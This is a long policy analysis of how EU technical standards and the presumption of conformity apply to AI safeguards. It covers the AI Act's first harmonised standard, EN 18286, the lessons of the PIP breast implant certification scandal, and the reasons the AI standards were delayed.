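# Technical standards and the presumption of conformity as tests of whether AI safeguards are adequate

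## How an outside standard could decide whether a safeguard is good enough

A technical standard is a document that sets out how to make, test or manage something, in terms that many organisations can apply in the same way. Legislators often use standards to fill in laws that state only a goal. In the European Union, a manufacturer that applies the right kind of standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat its product as lawful unless they can show that it is not. This presumption applies to toys, lifts, machinery and many other products, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 extends it to artificial intelligence, including the most capable general-purpose models. The developers of those models have so far mostly decided for themselves whether the safeguards on a dangerous model are adequate. A safeguard here is any measure that reduces the risk from a model's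 dangerous capability, and safeguards are adequate when they bring a given risk down to an acceptable level.

Suppose a developer tests a new general-purpose model before release and finds that it can guide people with modest laboratory training through steps in making a biological weapon that they could not otherwise complete. The developer's own safety framework lists this ability as a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. The developer therefore adds misuse filters that scan every request and answer and block those related to weapons. It also tightens the protection of the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, because anyone who stole a copy could run the model without the filters. In the developer's own trials, the filters stop 98 of 100 attempts to get help with weapons. Only thirty employees can now access the weights.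 The developer declares its safeguards adequate and plans to release the model next month.

Whether it is right depends on three things that call for different kinds of evidence.

- Acceptability: how much risk may remain? Two attempts in a hundred still succeed. What that means in lives depends on how many people try and how often the model's help would lead to a working weapon. Even with perfect figures for both, someone would have to decide how much of that danger the public should bear in return for the model's benefits.
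- Sufficiency: which measures bring the risk down to that level? This is an engineering question, and the company's evidence on it is thin. The 98 came from testers whom the company chose, and a patient attacker may find a phrasing that they missed.
- Implementation: did the company do what it described? Perhaps the filters run on its own website but not on the version that a cloud partner sells. Perhaps thirty people have access on paper and ninety in practice. An auditor with logs and access lists can find out.

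If a rule required "filters appropriate to the risk", an auditor could confirm that filters exist, but the company would still decide how much risk is acceptable and whether the filters are sufficient.

### What kind of yardstick

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs European standardisation, defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body adopts for repeated or continuous application, and "with which compliance is not compulsory". The regulation recognises three such bodies at European level. CEN and CENELEC write the standards for the AI Act, and ETSI covers telecommunications. A *harmonised* standard is a European standard that one of these bodies adopts at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to help apply an EU law.

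People loosely use several other words to mean a standard. A code, such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, is a set of commitments for a particular group of companies to sign, and no standards body has to adopt it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It produces a number, like the 98 above, and someone has to choose the pass mark separately. A certificate is an assessor's statement that a product or an organisation met a given standard at the time of the assessment, so it can be no more demanding than that standard. The security levels that RAND, a research organisation, has proposed for model weights are a grading scale that a standard could build on.

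What a standard requires matters as much as what it is called. An outcome requirement sets a result that the safeguard must achieve, such as filters stopping 99 of 100 attempts in a specified test. A process requirement sets out what the developer must do, such as test its filters before every release, keep the results and have someone outside the team review them. A company can fully meet the process requirement with a poor filter.

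*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief published after the Act's adoption by the JRC, the European Commission's in-house research service, calls for clear requirements on both processes and the outcomes to achieve. It also says that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every system, in which case they should set rules for how a provider chooses and justifies its own thresholds. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that general AI standards cannot set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector, since a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be intolerable in a tool for medical diagnosis. They propose a general standard that supplies the test methods and a narrower standard for each field that supplies the thresholds.

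A narrow standard for biological-weapons filters could follow that pattern. Its drafters would have to pick the number, which means deciding how much risk the public should carry. They would also need a test that gives the same result in different laboratories. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a model can answer the same input differently from one run to the next, and they propose that standards define reproducibility as the stability of a measured property within stated limits. That would work for a filter's average success rate, but less well for the rare, ingenious attack, which matters most here.

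### The division of labour since 1985

European legislators once wrote technical detail into the law. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Blue Guide* (2022), the Commission's handbook on product rules, this "Old Approach" was unwieldy, partly because such laws needed the agreement of every member state until 1986. In the *Cassis de Dijon* judgment of 1979, the European Court of Justice held that a country could keep out another member state's products only if they failed essential requirements. This implied that EU-wide laws could also be limited to essential requirements.

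The Council of the European Union adopted the method in its *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach*. Legislators write the essential requirements into law, preferably as results that a product must achieve, and standards bodies supply the technical detail. Products that follow the resulting standards are presumed to conform to the requirements. Manufacturers may meet the requirements in another way if they can prove that they have done so. The method produced about 27 directives, compared with about 700 of the traditional kind, but each new directive covered a far wider range of goods.

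The *Blue Guide* also limits the method to fields where essential requirements can be distinguished from technical specifications, the products are alike enough to share requirements, and the hazards lend themselves to standardisation. The invented case fits the first condition poorly. The share of attempts that a filter must stop looks like a technical specification, which engineers would settle in committee, but it also comes close to stating how much risk is acceptable, which the method reserves for the legislature. The line can also blur in the AI Act, which calls for cybersecurity "appropriate" to the circumstances and the risks. Whoever defines that word in concrete terms decides much of what counts as adequate.

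### From request to citation

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission to a European standards body. The Commission first consults the standards bodies and the EU-funded organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests, and submits its draft request to a committee of member states' representatives. The request sets the standard's scope and deadline. Under Regulation 1025/2012, the standard must also be "market-driven", be based on consensus and take account of the public interest. The standards body has one month to accept or refuse the request. Since a 2022 amendment, only delegates of the national standards bodies may make that decision or the later decision to adopt the finished text, so companies that belong to a European body cannot vote directly on either.

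A technical committee drafts the standard. For the AI Act, this is Joint Technical Committee 21 of CEN and CENELEC, whose experts join through their national bodies. Bisconti and Galisai explain that the experts use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. The choice of verb has legal weight because, as the JRC notes, a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. An annex to the standard matches its clauses with the articles of the law they aim to cover. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers. In its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025, the Commission said these officials explain the law and flag problems early but do not take part in drafting and have no vote.

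The draft then goes to public enquiry, where any interested party may comment, and the national bodies then vote on the final text. If they approve it, each must issue it unchanged as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

At this point the document is a harmonised standard, but it has no legal effect until the Commission assesses whether it meets the Commission's request and the legal requirements it aims to cover. For AI, the Commission plans to have its own staff do this, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The criteria include leaving no room for arbitrary choices, having reproducible tests, and setting requirements for the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. The last criterion seems at odds with the Commission's request for a standard on quality management systems, which are an organisation's documented procedures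 for making its products meet requirements. If the assessment is favourable, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, where EU laws are published, and the presumption of conformity applies from then on. The Commission may also refuse to cite the standard, or cite it with restrictions.

Under Regulation 1025/2012, only a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection to a standard. They can do so before or after citation, with a detailed explanation of where the standard falls short of the law. The Commission may then withhold, restrict or withdraw the citation, but it cannot rewrite the standard, which remains a European standard until the body that adopted it decides otherwise. A university laboratory that found a flaw in a cited test for weapons filters would have to persuade a government, the Parliament or the Commission to act.

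### What the presumption does, and how an authority can rebut it

Under Article 40(1) of the AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, a high-risk AI system or general-purpose AI model that conforms to "harmonised standards or parts thereof" is "presumed to be in conformity" with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2) or, as applicable, its obligations for general-purpose models (Chapter V, Sections 2 and 3). The presumption applies only if the Official Journal has published the references of those standards under Regulation 1025/2012, and only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations".

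The European Commission's answers to common questions about AI standardisation describe the presumption as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, which must disprove conformity. Suppose the invented developer could rely on a cited standard for misuse filters. It would show that it had run the prescribed tests and reached the prescribed score. A regulator with doubts could then no longer ask the developer to justify its filters from first principles and would need its own evidence that they fell short of the law. If the standard did not cover theft of the weights, the presumption would not apply to the developer's protections against it.

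A company may legally ignore the standard, but it must then show by other means that it meets the legal requirements, which under many product laws means paying for an outside assessor. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer check its own product instead if it has applied harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets a manufacturer with a high-risk AI system in such a product use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's high-risk requirements. Any gap in the standard matters more in those cases because no independent examiner checks the product.

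According to the *Blue Guide*, harmonised standards never replace the essential requirements, and manufacturers remain fully responsible for identifying their product's risks and the requirements that therefore apply. *Presumption of conformity*, a note from KAN, Germany's commission on standards for occupational safety, warns that even citation in the Official Journal does not guarantee that a standard covers every necessary aspect.

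Authorities can rebut the presumption. The Commission told the Ombudsman that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant", which is looser than the Act's wording. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* gives the procedure for AI systems. A national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products already on sale, must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system poses a risk. If the system fails the Act's requirements, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does not act, the authority must restrict the system itself and tell the Commission and the other member states why. One reason it can give is "shortcomings in the harmonised standards", so the drafters of the Act plainly expected that a system might follow a cited standard and still break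 the law. If the Commission agrees with the national measure, it must then open the objection procedure against the standard itself under Article 81, which SpringLex reproduces.

Authorities can also act without rebutting the presumption of conformity. Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, if an authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still poses a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests, it must require the company to remove that risk. The Act therefore lets a standard create a presumption that a system is lawful, but leaves the final decision on whether it is safe enough to a public authority.

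### The AI Act's two tracks

Most of these rules were written for high-risk AI systems, whose use could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Examples include a safety component in a machine and software that screens job applicants. The Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately, according to what they can do. The most capable are classed as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and their providers have extra safety and security duties. The invented developer's model belongs in that category. Articles 79 and 82 are written for AI systems, and a different section of the Act covers the supervision of general-purpose model providers.

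Article 40(1) covers both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but the standards so far concern only high-risk systems. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023 and replaced that request in 2025. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. The standards bodies missed two deadlines and published the first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management systems, in October 2026. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by that month, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated on 21 October 2026. It instead points providers of these models to the Code of Practice, which does not confer a presumption of conformity.

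The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the companies subject to them have no standards to follow. CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for high-risk systems, whose duties will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Legislators postponed those duties partly because the standards were late.

As a fallback, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, these give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, so the Commission's description of the presumption as "unique to harmonised standards" is not quite accurate. The Commission can adopt them only if it has already requested a harmonised standard on the duties in question and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered a deficient standard. It has made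 no such request for general-purpose models, so it cannot yet use Article 41 for them. The invented developer therefore cannot currently obtain a presumption of conformity for its filters or its weight protection by any route, however good they are.

### The case for delegation and the case against

Supporters of delegation cite expertise, legal certainty and equal treatment. Turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly technical people with industry experience, the Commission told the Ombudsman, and it is reasonable for the companies that will use the standards to help write them. A company that knows in advance what will count as compliance can invest accordingly and faces less risk of a legal challenge. Without a shared standard, Bisconti and Galisai write, every provider invents its own proof of adequacy and every assessor has to interpret evidence that differs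 from one case to the next. A shared test also holds rivals to the same demands. The Commission's standardisation request mentions in particular the smaller developers, which would find it hardest to devise and defend a method of their own. These arguments have some force in the invented case, because a regulator that received five developers' home-made filter tests would struggle to say which of them had done enough.

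Critics object that the people who write standards are making law without the constraints that bind lawmakers. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint prompted the Ombudsman's inquiry, argues that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public cannot find out whom the experts work for or read the minutes of their meetings. It relies on the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. The Commission answers that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited, that it checks every text before then, and that governments and the Parliament can object. But it also told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows the proper procedure and meets the legal requirements. This division of responsibility is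 more troubling when a standard sets the share of weapons requests that a filter may let through than when it sets the thickness of a pressure vessel's wall. The committee would propose that share, though the Commission could decline to cite the standard.

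## The first harmonised standard under the AI Act, and what a certified quality system can miss

EN 18286:2026 is the first standard that lets a company claim a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. It sets requirements for the quality management system that Article 17 obliges every provider of a high-risk AI system to have, so it covers how the company is run and only indirectly what its AI does. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

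National standards bodies sell the final text. The draft they circulated for comment, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), is public and contains every clause, though the final version renumbers some.

### What a provider has to do

The draft standard, prEN 18286, defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. In ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality includes what customers expect. Under the draft's definition, a hiring tool that satisfies its buyers but discriminates against older applicants would be of poor quality. This definition surprises many people who are unfamiliar with quality management in regulated industries, as adamleonsmith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter article on the draft.

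Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants, a use the Act treats as high-risk. Under clause 4, it lists the legal requirements that apply, decides which of its AI systems the quality system covers, and writes a compliance strategy. It then chooses how to meet each of the Act's essential requirements, such as human oversight or accuracy. It may use a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, common specifications from the Commission, another standard, or its own technical solution. If it relies on an uncited standard or its own solution, it has to record which requirements this leaves uncovered, justify its measures and supply objective evidence that they work.

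Clauses 5 to 7 deal with people and resources. Top management sets a quality policy, provides staff and equipment, and assigns responsibilities. One specific role must be accountable for approving risk controls. The company remains responsible for work it outsources. Its staff must be competent, and the company must consider foreseeable misuse of the system when deciding what competence they need. It must also be ready to give an authority documents on reasoned request, and must tell the authority if a faulty system presents a risk. Clause 6 requires the company to plan for the possibility that the quality system itself will fail, which a note distinguishes from the risk that the AI will hurt someone.

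That second kind of risk comes up in clause 8, the part of the draft that deals most directly with the product. The company must run a risk management system throughout the product's life, and may use prEN 18228, a separate draft standard on risk management, "in whole or in part". The company also defines the software's intended purpose and turns the legal requirements into specifications for features that engineers can build and check. These specifications must be complete, unambiguous and consistent with one another.

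The hiring company then tests its product. Its test plans must be reproducible and must include "methods and numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, but the draft doesn't set any limits itself. If the company's plan allows its ranking to disagree with a panel of experienced recruiters in 20% of cases, and the company measures 17% and releases the product, it has done what the testing clause requires. The company must also review whether its specifications cover the applicable law, but it conducts that review itself.

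Clause 8 also covers data, from collection and labelling to deletion, as well as technical documentation and instructions for use. The wording is weaker on some of the matters that outsiders might care about most. For example, the company "should consider" consulting people whose rights the software may affect, and the annex that describes how to do so is only informative.

Clause 9 begins at release and requires the company to be able to identify each version of the software and trace it to every business that received it. The company also sets criteria for suppliers, reviews changes, monitors how the product performs in use and acts on new risks. It must report a serious incident to the authorities within two days if it involves critical infrastructure, ten days if someone has died and 15 days in other cases. Clause 10 requires periodic reviews of the whole quality system against measurable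 criteria, with an extra review whenever an incident investigation finds the system inadequate. The draft does not oblige the company to audit itself, though it says a review "should" include the results of internal and external audits. A channel for employees to raise concerns is also optional.

These demands are sensible, and a company that met them all honestly would probably notice many problems that a disorganised rival would miss. But almost every clause requires the company to make a decision, write it down and keep to it, without specifying what the decision should be.

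### How far the presumption reaches

Annex ZA, the table that matches the standard's clauses with articles of the Act, sets the limits of the presumption. In the final version, the presumption covers Article 17(1), which lists the elements of the quality management system, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires a provider to draw up technical documentation before selling a high-risk system and keep it up to date. The draft also listed Article 72, on monitoring after sale, but the final version omits it. The draft marks Article 17(2), which adjusts the duties to the size of the company, as "not covered".

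Under the draft's entry for Article 17(1)(g), which requires the quality system to include a risk management system, a provider gets the presumption only if its risk management complies with Article 9. EN 18286 does not establish that compliance. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, explains that only the mandatory clauses count towards the presumption, so following the guidance in the annexes adds nothing to it.

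For the hiring company, the position is as follows.

| Requirement of the Act | What following EN 18286 gives the provider |
| --- | --- |
| Quality management system (Article 17(1)) | A presumption, with risk management depending on separate compliance with Article 9 |
| Having technical documentation before sale and updating it (Article 11(1), first sentence) | A presumption |
| What the documentation must contain and demonstrate (rest of Article 11) | None: the provider must show that the file is complete and supports its claims |
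| Risk management (Article 9) | None: the provider must show that it found the risks and reduced them to an acceptable level |
| Data governance (Article 10) | None: the provider must show that its data suit the purpose and that it has dealt with bias |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12 to 14) | None: the provider must show that these work in the system it sells |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | None: the provider must show that the levels it achieved are appropriate |

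An authority that doubted the company's procedures would need its own evidence to rebut the presumption. If it doubted the software, the company would still bear the burden of proof. The 20% limit in the test plan would prove that the company had set a limit, but the company would then have to explain why getting one ranking in five wrong satisfies Article 15.

This follows from the rule that the presumption applies only to what the standard covers. The Commission does not fully guarantee that coverage either. *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016), the European Commission's procedure for checking standards before citation, requires officials to be reasonably sure, but not certain, that a standard meets the law.

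Even the presumption for Article 17 is open to legal challenge. Article 40(1) attaches the presumption for high-risk systems to the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, which ends at Article 15, while Article 17 is in Section 3. The European Commission's revised standardisation request likewise ties the presumption to Articles 9 to 15. The draft standard also places the Act's essential requirements in Section 2, yet its Annex ZA provides for a presumption of conformity with Article 17(1). The Commission evidently saw no obstacle, since it cited the standard. Someone suing a provider could still argue that an annex to a private standard cannot create a presumption that the Act does not provide, and it is unclear how a court would rule.

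EN 18286 requires a provider to have procedures for human oversight and cybersecurity, but it leaves how much of each is enough to other standards, which CEN and CENELEC are still writing. The two bodies have described the standard in larger terms. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that "This standard changes everything" and presents it as a fundamental step towards demonstrating compliance. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) promises consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, and adds that the standard addresses human oversight and cybersecurity.

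### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

The European Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, could serve for Article 17 instead of a new standard, and ruled it unsuitable. ISO/IEC 42001 had come out in December 2023, and companies were already buying certificates against it. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that the standard and the Act understand risk in fundamentally different ways, and that their management systems have different overall objectives.

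ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own goals, and that effect can be good or bad. prEN 18286 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety or rights, to property or to the environment. Suppose the hiring software wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants with disabilities. A company considering its own objectives could weigh the likely lawsuits and bad publicity and decide to accept them. Under the Act's approach, the harm to the applicants counts even if none of them ever finds out. The two approaches overlap, because ISO/IEC 42001 also has organisations assess how their AI affects individuals and society, but it leaves them more room to decide what to do about the results.

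The other difficulty is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation choose controls from a list. adamleonsmith writes that a harmonised standard may not leave this sort of choice to the provider.

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 also cover different things. In *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, a webinar for the certification company BSI, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) compare ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 and find nothing in the standard on reporting serious incidents, communicating with authorities or planning for conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. They judge the overlap between the two standards to be large in the clauses on leadership, planning and staff and smallest in the controls on individual products. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines whether an organisation governs its AI responsibly, while an EN 18286 audit examines whether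 its quality system keeps each of a defined set of AI systems in line with the Act. BSI sells training and certification, so it has a commercial interest in companies needing both standards, but the gaps listed in the webinar are easy to confirm from the text of Article 17.

The rejection shows that a standard can be respectable and cover the right subject without conferring the presumption of conformity. The Commission objected only that ISO/IEC 42001 was the wrong kind of management system. It could hardly have objected to relying on a management system at all, because Article 17 requires one.

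### A management standard against the Commission's checklist

The Commission's checklist for citing a standard suits standards for machine parts better than standards for management systems. It calls for reproducible tests that can demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way, requirements on the product instead of the company, no room for arbitrary choices, and coherence with EU law. A standard should also not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably. CEN-CENELEC's guide for committees, *Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal*, also requires standards to contain objectively verifiable requirements and test methods.

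EN 18286 conflicts with the checklist's demand for requirements on the product. The draft has clauses called "Resources" and "Competence" and several pages on top management. It covers these subjects because Article 17 itself imposes such duties on the company. The Commission's 2016 procedure lists competence requirements for companies and their employees among the things that do not normally belong in a product standard, but that list concerns content outside the Commission's request, and the request for AI standards expressly included Article 17. The checklist's demand therefore should not apply here, since a standard for a law about organisations has to set requirements for organisations.

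The demand for verifiable requirements is harder to meet. Two auditors working separately should agree on whether the hiring company has a test plan, whether the plan contains a numerical limit and whether someone approved it before the release date. But two laboratories given the standard and a copy of the software could not produce comparable results, because the standard requires the provider to write the test and contains none for them to run. EN 18286 also leaves room for arbitrary choices. It does not let a provider skip a procedure, as ISO/IEC 42001 might, but it does let the provider decide what result the procedure must reach.

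About a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the draft AI standards in February 2025, and one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements. That is hard to fix in a quality management standard meant for hiring software, medical scanners and border control.

Supporters of EN 18286 can fairly answer that it was designed to work with other standards. Naderi and colleagues describe the quality system as the place where a provider brings together the standards on risk, data, accuracy and cybersecurity. They say that EN 18286 is neither a risk management system nor a procedure for assessing products. Once the other standards exist, a provider could use the accuracy standard's test methods in its clause 8 test plan, which would close much of the gap. For now, EN 18286 is the only cited standard, and an auditor can verify mostly records under it. Whether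 records are enough depends on how well they match the product, a question another industry has already faced in a case involving several hundred thousand people.

### The breast implants behind the certificate

EU medical device law relied on audited quality systems long before the AI Act. Under the 1993 device directive (93/42/EEC), a manufacturer of breast implants could obtain the CE mark, the sign of compliance with EU product law, by having a notified body approve its quality system. A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that a member state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessments. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

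Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company founded by Jean-Claude Mas, hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland for this purpose in 1997. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system and renewed the approval over the following years. Meanwhile, PIP filled most of its implants with a cheap gel it made from industrial silicone, although its file named an approved medical gel from an American supplier. In March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures, inspectors from the French regulator visited the factory and discovered the substitution. The regulator took the implants off the market, and PIP went into liquidation the same month.

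An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women in some 65 countries had PIP implants. About 47,000 of them lived in the United Kingdom and about 30,000 in France, where the government advised removal in December 2011. A British review led by Bruce Keogh, medical director of the National Health Service, concluded in 2012 that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands. It found no evidence that the gel caused long-term illness, but many thousands of women had further surgery.

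TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the EU's Court of Justice. It announced every visit in advance, and it never examined PIP's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. Mas told French police that he had instructed his staff to conceal the truth from the auditors, and that ten days' notice made this easy. Employees hid the unapproved materials and removed traces of them from the paperwork. The auditors saw a well-documented process for making implants from approved gel, but that process existed mainly for their benefit.

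Invoices were harder to disguise. PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, so comparing the supplier's deliveries with the factory's output would have raised questions. An inspector of ordinary skill could also find problems at the factory. The US Food and Drug Administration inspected it in 2000, when PIP wanted to sell a different, saline-filled implant in America, and sent the company a warning letter listing failures in its manufacturing controls.

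### What the courts made of it

PIP had no money left, so patients sought compensation from the company that had certified it. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required of a notified body.

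In *Schmitt* (C-219/15), decided on 16 February 2017, the Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or a manufacturer's business records. If it had evidence that a device might not comply, however, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the end users of devices, but that national law determines whether patients can claim compensation for a notified body's culpable failure.

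On the Court's reading of the directive, a certifier had to look harder only when there was some sign of trouble. The ordinary audit was not designed to uncover signs that a manufacturer wanted to hide, so TÜV Rheinland could in principle have carried out its routine duties correctly and still have certified an implant filled with industrial silicone.

National courts then reached different conclusions. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, finding no evidence that should have put TÜV Rheinland on alert. In February 2020, in another case, it held that the rules on notified bodies do protect patients and can support a claim for damages, and it sent that case back for a fresh decision. In October 2018 France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, overturned a judgment in TÜV Rheinland's favour, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent.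 In June 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU ban on discrimination by nationality did not apply to a limit in PIP's own insurance, which covered only women operated on in France. A patient's chance of compensation thus depended heavily on where she had surgery and where she sued.

### Fraud, inspection and the value of the standard

TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that it was a victim of PIP, and a French criminal court treated it as one when it convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013. Those who trust certified quality systems have a good argument here. The rules on quality management already required PIP to control its materials and keep truthful records, and PIP deliberately broke them. If a stricter text had required more documents, Mas would have forged those too. On this view, the scandal resulted from a dishonest manufacturer and a credulous inspector, and we can learn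 little from it about quality standards as such.

This explanation of the cause seems right, but it does not make the certificate adequate. The people who relied on it wanted to know what was in the implants, and the audit had established only what the manufacturer had documented. European legislators seem to have accepted both points. Their reforms kept quality-system approval but changed the inspections so that someone would compare the documents with the product.

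In September 2013 the Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years, check samples of recent production, and compare purchases of crucial raw materials with the number of finished devices. That comparison would have caught PIP. Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which replaced the old directive and has applied since May 2021, turned much of this into law. Notified bodies must audit a manufacturer at least once a year and visit without notice at least once every five years. For the highest-risk devices, they must test essential parts or materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities match the number of finished devices. Manufacturers must also have enough financial cover to meet potential claims.

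The AI Act adopted this tradition's quality system but only some of its inspections. For most high-risk systems, the provider verifies its own compliance with Article 17, as adamleonsmith explains, and a notified body examines the quality system only in certain cases, such as remote biometric identification. A slide by Naderi and colleagues wrongly shows every provider of a high-risk system undergoing third-party assessment. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the inspections that already apply to those products. Where a notified body does supervise a quality system under the Act's own procedure, the 2024 text provides for periodic audits and allows extra tests of the AI system, but does not require surprise visits. Most providers of high-risk AI will have less outside supervision than PIP had.

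Deception may also be easier with software. PIP had to hide drums of silicone, whereas a provider can show an auditor one version of a system and run another for its customers. But an auditor with access to the live service can compare the two versions quickly and with little effort, and can test thousands of outputs without destroying the product, which is impossible with implants. EN 18286 helps a little by making providers track their versions, but someone still has to check those records against what is actually running.

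The invented developer from the previous section would gain no presumption of conformity from EN 18286, because Article 17 binds providers of high-risk systems and this company sells a general-purpose model. It could still adopt the standard voluntarily. Naderi and colleagues estimate that, for a provider outside the high-risk category, an auditor could assess about 47% of the clauses as written, while 37% would need reinterpretation and 16% would lose their content. Such an audit could do some good. The rules on versions would require the developer to know whether its cloud partner's copy of the model runs with the misuse filters. An auditor who pulled the access logs without warning might also find the ninety people who can reach the weights, whereas one who announced the visit would find the list of thirty. But the developer would choose the pass mark for its filters. If its test plan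 required 95 of 100 attempts to be blocked, its score of 98 would pass, and it could earn a truthful certificate without anyone outside the company asking whether the public should accept the two attempts that got through.

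## Why the AI Act's standards came late

The European Commission requested the AI Act's standards on 22 May 2023 and cited the first of them, EN 18286, on 14 October 2026, almost 41 months later. CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines, the first in April 2025.

Forty-one months is quick for a European standard. The average is six years, which the Commission wants to cut to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission first allowed 23 months for the AI standards, about a third of the average, even though there was little agreed practice to write down. The lateness is therefore partly due to the short timetable. The rest has institutional and scientific causes, which may need separate remedies.

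### The timetable

CEN and CENELEC set up their AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent its request for standards while the Act was still under negotiation, so for more than a year the committee worked towards a law whose final text appeared only in July 2024. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) takes part in the committee. In April 2025, its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* told readers to anticipate delays and expected drafts to enter public enquiry one after another over the summer.

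In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one that matched the final Act, and moved the deadline to August. CEN and CENELEC could hardly have met it, because a public enquiry takes 12 weeks and none had begun on any of the requested standards. The first enquiry, on the draft of EN 18286, ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, as adamleonsmith records.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up the drafting. On 19 November the Commission proposed to start the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were ready. The European Union adopted the resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), on 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. It postponed those rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, such as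 hiring software, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the recitals, the legislators attribute the postponement to late standards, common specifications and guidance, and also to member states that were slow to set up their national authorities.

The Commission originally linked the dates to the standards, but legislators chose fixed dates, so more delay in the committee will not by itself postpone the law again. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels only bought itself time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which is a separate dispute. But this description of the changes fits the standards well enough, because the Omnibus gave the drafters more time to turn the same requirements into tests.

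### What is still unfinished

EN 18286 covers only the provider's quality management. The other requested standards were still in development on 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service. The table lists the main ones from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*, a data sheet that Luxembourg's standards authorities issued in July 2026. The dates come from ETUC's June and December 2025 newsletters.

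| Unfinished standard | Plan in June 2025 | Plan in December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Ballot on the committee's draft under way | Finish the draft by mid-December |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3) | Decide by the end of June whether to split the standard | Public enquiry from 23 January 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Public enquiry in July 2025 | New draft by Christmas, comments settled by the end of January 2026 |
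| Bias (prEN 18283) and datasets (prEN 18284) | Ballot in August 2025 | Working drafts by early 2026 |
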